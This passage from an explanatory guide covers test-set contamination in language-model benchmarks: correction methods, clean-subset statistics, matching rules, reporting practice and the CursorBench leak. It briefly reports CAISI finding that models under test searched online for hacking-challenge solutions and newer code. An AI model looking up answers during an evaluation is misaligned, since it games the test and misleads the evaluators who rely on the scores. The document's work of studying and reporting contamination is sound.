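Small changes kept the test much the same but did little to stop models from using memorized answers. None of the 16 strategies meant to preserve a question's meaning resisted contamination significantly better than the unchanged questions on every one of the five benchmarks. The four strategies that changed the meaning did resist contamination on both benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but they greatly reduced fidelity to the original test.

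Some rewrites were faulty. One TruthfulQA question asks at what age "you" can vote. A rewriting program added a passage about democracy in the United States, which made the original answer wrong. Another program took a question about the products of an acid-base reaction and turned it into a much harder one, which compares the reaction with others of that type. A person has to check each such change, which cancels much of the work saved by not writing new items.

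Fidelity is a slightly harsh measure for multiple-choice tests. A model that is guessing may pick a different answer when the options are shuffled, which lowers fidelity even though the question is no harder. The contamination was also unusually strong because it came from fine-tuning at the end of training. Rewriting might work better against an older leak from pretraining that the model only partly retains.

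### Correcting the score during the test

To keep using a leaked benchmark, some testers rewrite each question just before the model sees it. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, a clean version of Llama 3 8B scored 57.6% on a set of MMLU questions, and a version that had trained on them three times scored 92.1%. Rewriting the questions at test time lowered the higher score only to 88.6%, so about nine-tenths of the inflation remained.

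Other methods keep the question unchanged and alter the model's output or internal calculations, but they can overcorrect. One draws many answers from the model and adjusts for suspiciously uniform ones. It lowered a contaminated Mistral model's score from 89.2% to 22.4%, about half the clean model's 45.1%. *When Benchmarks Leak* proposes slightly changing the numbers that represent each word inside the model, to make its answers more like those of a less exposed version. This method lowered the same Mistral model's score to 45.8%, close to the clean score, but left Llama 3 at 74.1%.

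When Sun, Zhan and Gales tried that method on their Llama 3.2 model, it brought the score on the leaked half of MMLU-Pro to 42.7%, close to the clean score of 43.4%, but also lowered the score on the unseen half from 42.2% to 32.0%.

Their own method has the same weakness. It trains five copies of the contaminated model with the data in different orders. The copies' confidence in a memorised answer varies more than their confidence in an easy one, so the method lowers the probability of the right answer wherever the copies disagree. Its strongest setting gave 43.7% on the leaked half and 30.0% on the unseen half, or about 37% overall. An accurate score would have been about 43%, and the uncorrected score was 51%. The correction replaced an overestimate of about 8 points with an underestimate of about 6, and it works only if a developer is willing to release five versions of a model.

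## Reporting a score and judging one

No method reliably corrects a contaminated score, so readers depend on what the developer publishes alongside it, which is often nothing. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found information about overlap for only nine of the 30 models they examined. Four of these had openly licensed training data that anyone could search, and the developers of the other five had published their methods and statistics.

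### The clean-subset comparison

The usual statistic is the estimated performance gain, the full score minus the score on the clean subset. Let f be the share of items flagged for overlap with the training data, d the accuracy on them and q the accuracy on the clean subset. The full score S is fd + (1 − f)q, so the gain is

S − q = f(d − q)

The gain can be small because the search flagged few items or because the model did about equally well on both groups.

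OpenAI made this comparison for GPT-3. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the search flagged 29% of PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the score on the clean subset was 3 points lower. OpenAI marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) added a significance test. Meta sorted each benchmark's items into four overlapping groups by how much they matched the training data, and counted an effect only if all four groups' scores differed from the expected score by more than two standard errors. Only HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, and the humanities part of MMLU passed the test. Li and colleagues called the analysis "quite incomplete" because it gave results for just two benchmarks, but their own search produced similar figures. For the largest model on HellaSwag, they found a gap of 7.3 points between flagged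 and other items, while Meta found 7.4. Meta had flagged only 8.4% of the items, so its gap amounted to about 0.6 points on the full score.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) instead reports the gain on the full score. The table shows some of its estimates, in points, for the three model sizes.

| Benchmark | Items flagged | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
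| PIQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 |

Some of these estimated gains cannot be taken as inflation. The 405B model scored 85.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, so a gain of 41 points would mean it scored only about 45% on the clean 5%. More likely, that score is low because BIG-Bench Hard combines many different tasks and the clean items come mostly from a few of the harder ones. For each benchmark, Meta also chose the threshold that gave the largest significant gain, which tends to exaggerate the estimates.

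### Why the clean subset can mislead

The flagged items may have been easier than the others to begin with. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that easy items are plausibly shorter, more formulaic and more likely to recur online. If so, the clean subset is harder than the full benchmark, and the comparison overstates inflation. If people mostly discuss the hardest problems online, removing those leaves an easier test, and the comparison understates inflation.

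Missed duplicates also make inflation look smaller. If the search misses a paraphrase of a test item in the training data, the item stays in the clean subset and raises that subset's score. Training on the flagged items can raise it too, by improving the model's answers to the other items, as happened with MuSR.

*Excess Separability* proposes a correction for difficulty. The tester gives the items to several models older than the benchmark, measures each item's difficulty by the share of models that answer it correctly, and resamples the two groups until they match in difficulty. Suitable models are hard to find. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* found that for nine of its 11 benchmarks, none of its 12 models had an early enough training cut-off.

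### Choosing what counts as a match

The share of items flagged depends on the matching rule, and developers have used many. In 2024, Singh and colleagues proposed the Contamination Threshold Analysis Method (ConTAM) for choosing between them. Each rule gives every item an overlap score from 0 to 1. The researchers lower the threshold step by step to flag more items, and plot the estimated performance gain against the share flagged. If the gain keeps rising, the model does unusually well on the newly flagged items. If it falls, the rule has probably started to flag harmless matches.

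One study compared four rules for measuring how much of a test item appears in the training data, using 13 benchmarks and seven models. Three of the rules add up all the matching passages in an item, while the fourth counts only the longest one. Suppose a 50-token question consists of five 10-token stock phrases, each from a different web page. Adding the matches gives an overlap of 100%, but the longest match covers only 20%. The longest-match rule revealed significant gains on ten benchmarks, including three where the other rules showed none. Requiring matches longer than eight tokens, or more than one occurrence in the training data, made the rules miss items that seemed to have helped the model.

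For the largest Llama 1 model, the best rules gave estimated gains of about 18 points on HumanEval and at least 10 on MMLU. Meta's paper on Llama 3 gives no estimate for either benchmark because its rule flagged too many items to leave a usable clean subset. That rule added up all the matches, so the longest-match rule might have left enough clean items for an estimate.

ConTAM assumes what it is meant to measure. A rule that happens to pick out easy items will also show a large gain, so Singh and colleagues limit the method to rules that already make sense as signs of contamination. The method also counts a leak that did not help the model as a false alarm. It can help a developer choose a threshold, but the gain is only a correlation.

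### Three figures for one result

Suppose a benchmark has 500 items and the search flags 60. The model gets 54 of the flagged items right and 330 of the other 440. If a is the accuracy it would have had on the flagged items without the leak, its clean score on the whole benchmark is

(330 + 60a) / 500

Three common ways of reporting the result amount to different assumptions about a:

| Figure | Score | Assumption |
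|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 76.8% | a = 90%: the leak gained the model nothing |
| Clean score | 75.0% | a = 75%: the flagged items were as hard as the rest |
| Floor | 66.0% | a = 0: the model would have missed every flagged item |

The floor is very pessimistic for a model that gets three-quarters of the other items right. Its clean score would be 72.0% if the flagged items were hard and it would have solved only half of them, or 76.2% if they were easy and it would have solved 85%.

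All three figures assume that the other 440 items are clean. Suppose the search missed another 30 leaked items, and the model got 27 of those right. The score on the remaining 410 items would be 303 out of 410, or 73.9%, and the floor would drop from 66.0% to 60.6%. The 66.0% floor therefore accounts only for the leaks that the developer found.

The 75.0% score on the clean subset has a margin of error of about 4 points. That is larger than the 1.8-point gain, but the gain could still be real because the full benchmark and the clean subset share 440 items. A better test compares the 90% score on the flagged items with the 75% score on the others. That gap of 15 points is about 2.6 times its standard error. Singh and colleagues instead divide the gain by the standard error of the clean-subset score, which gives only 0.9 here. Their test can miss a real difference when the search flags few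 items.

### Estimating the missing figure

A developer can try to estimate a instead of assuming it. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add a few test items to the training data at known rates. These show how well a detector recognises leaked items in that particular model. A second model then predicts whether the first would have got each item right without the leak. The corrected score is the average over all items of

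(1 − m)y + mc

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the probability that the item leaked, and c is the probability of a right answer without the leak. If the model gets an item right, m is 80% and c is 50%, the item counts as 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 of a right answer.

The researchers tested this on the Hubble models and their clean twins, using simulated tests of 500 items in which 30% had leaked. When the leaked items were random, dropping the suspect ones worked well. When mostly hard items had leaked, dropping them left an easier test, and only methods that predicted the missing answers could recover the clean score.

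Ten planted items were enough to calibrate a simple detector, but the detectors did little better than guessing on items that had leaked only once. Predicting the answers was also difficult. One predictor was off by 0.3 points on MMLU as a whole, but by more than 20 on both the easy and the hard items. In the 500-item example, an error of 20 points on the 60 flagged items would shift the corrected score by 2.4 points, more than the gain the correction was meant to remove. The method also does not account for any improvement that leaked items bring on other items.

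Outsiders can at best give a range for how much contamination has raised a score. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) write two new versions of each public question and measure how much better a model does on the original. They do the same with questions that have never been public, where any gap must come from the rewriting or from chance. They subtract the second gap from the first to get the effect of exposure, then widen the range by an allowance in case rewriting affects the two sets differently. If the first gap is between 2 and 8 points, the second is between −1 and 3, and the allowance is 1 point, the effect is between −2 and 10 points.

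The two researchers found no sign of an advantage when they audited five open models on GSM8K and on ARC-Challenge, a science test. The upper end of the range was about 5 points or less in four of the ten model-test pairs and never above 21.

They then deliberately leaked questions to four models. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on paraphrases the models had never seen, so comparing the two would have revealed only about 6 points of the gain. Their low upper limits are therefore good evidence that the models didn't benefit much from knowing the exact wording, but much weaker evidence that the models had never seen the questions.

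### What to publish beside a score

Official guidance on contamination is still general. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, released a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment. The guidelines are voluntary, and one of their three sections covers analysing and reporting results. In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government evaluators, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* advises outside testers to consider contamination when they choose a benchmark and notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk, but it does not cover how to interpret the results.

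Academic advice is more specific but is mostly for the people who make benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. Its checklist for makers includes testing for contamination, keeping some items back, and checking whether the source material is in common training data. Only 16% of the benchmarks reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Without these, readers cannot tell whether a small gap between a full score and a clean one is real or due to chance.

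A developer reporting a score also needs to describe the model and the test run. The table gives one possible description for the 500-item example, with invented details.

| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | Version 2, all 500 items, first published in March 2025 |
| Training cut-offs | Pretraining: June 2025; post-training: January 2026 |
| Data searched | All pretraining text and post-training examples |
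| Matching method and threshold | Longest shared run of at least 8 tokens, covering at least 20% of the item |
| Items flagged | 60 of 500 (12%) |
| Scores | All items: 76.8%; clean subset: 75.0% ± 4.0 points; flagged items: 90.0% |
| Tools and network access | Python and live web search |
| Blocked sites | Hugging Face and two sites known to host the answers |
| Known exposure | A teacher model that had seen some of the items wrote 5% of the post-training examples |

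The row on data searched matters because developers may treat each stage of training differently. Meta's estimates for Llama 3 cover only the pretraining data. For post-training, Meta instead removed exact matches with the benchmark prompts.

Tool access is on the list because agents look up answers. CAISI found in its own test logs that models had searched the internet for solutions to hacking challenges and looked up newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair. The last row covers exposure the developer knows about but a text search would miss.

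### Publish, annotate or withdraw: CursorBench

Sometimes a developer knows about a leak but not how much it raised the score. In July 2026, the code-editor company Cursor and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which they trained together. SpaceXAI had already acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of its code. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's test of coding agents, which uses tasks from real sessions in its editor. Cursor said the exact impact was unclear, removed the code from the data for future models, and left CursorBench out of the launch results.

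The company still published the score elsewhere. Cursor listed Grok 4.5 seventh on its CursorBench 3.2 leaderboard with 66.7%, an asterisk and a note about the leak. A chart caption on Cursor's product page *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt* also listed CursorBench among the model's results.

An annotated score gives readers more information than a missing one, but ranking it implies more precision than it has. If the leak had added 2 points at every Grok setting, the model would have ranked tenth without it. Notes also get lost when others copy the numbers. Epoch AI takes its CursorBench results from Cursor's leaderboard, but Epoch's description of the benchmark doesn't mention the leak.

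Withdrawing the score avoids these problems, and the makers of Soofi S did so with their GPQA results. But if a developer deletes a score, readers may never learn that there was a leak. In a case like Cursor's, it is probably best to publish the score with the explanation but outside the ranking, and to leave it out of averages and advertising. GPT-3's asterisk was easier to justify because OpenAI also had a clean subset, which showed roughly how much the leak could have affected the score.

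Cursor trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of data from its editor, including developers' interactions with agents, and the benchmark's tasks come from sessions in the same editor. The footnote covers only the copy of Cursor's code, so readers would also need to know whether the company had removed the sessions behind the tasks from the training data.

A new version of the test could have shown how large the advantage was, but by October 2026 the leaderboard for CursorBench 4.0 no longer included Grok 4.5. Its successor, Grok 4.6, is a poor substitute because the result depends on which rival it is compared with. According to Cursor, Grok 4.5 tied with Claude Opus 5 on the old tasks at the "high" setting, while Grok 4.6 was 4.3 points behind it on the new ones, which suggests that the advantage was lost. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, was about a point ahead of the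 Grok model on both versions, which suggests almost no change.

### Questions to ask about a new headline score

These questions start with the ones that can settle the matter fastest.

1. **What is the score supposed to show?** If the claim is only that the model can do common tasks, earlier practice on them matters little. If the claim is that it can solve unfamiliar problems, the remaining questions all matter.
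2. **When did the questions and answers first appear anywhere?** Compare that date with the end of the last stage of training, not just the pretraining cut-off. If everything is newer than the model, skip to question 4.
3. **Who had access to the items before the test?** Look for a developer that funded, owns or built the benchmark, and for earlier test runs that sent the questions to its servers.
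4. **What could the model look up during the test?** If it had web access, look for a list of blocked sites and a review of the transcripts.
5. **How did the developer search for leaks, and in which data?** A search for exact matches says little about paraphrases and translations. If the developer reports no search at all, treat the exposure as unknown rather than as zero.
6. **How many items did the search flag, and what is the clean score?** If the search flagged nearly everything, the clean score depends on a small and possibly unusual group of items.
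7. **Is the model's lead larger than the uncertainty?** In the 500-item example, a 2-point lead over a rival would mean little, because the clean score could plausibly be several points lower than the raw one.
8. **Did the rival models get the same treatment?** Check that they had the same tools, prompts and number of attempts, and whether their developers also searched for leaks. Subtracting inflation from only one model's score makes the comparison less fair.
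9. **Does the result hold on a fresh or private test of the same skill?** If the model keeps its lead there, contamination of the old test matters much less. If it doesn't, check whether the new test is harder before blaming a leak.
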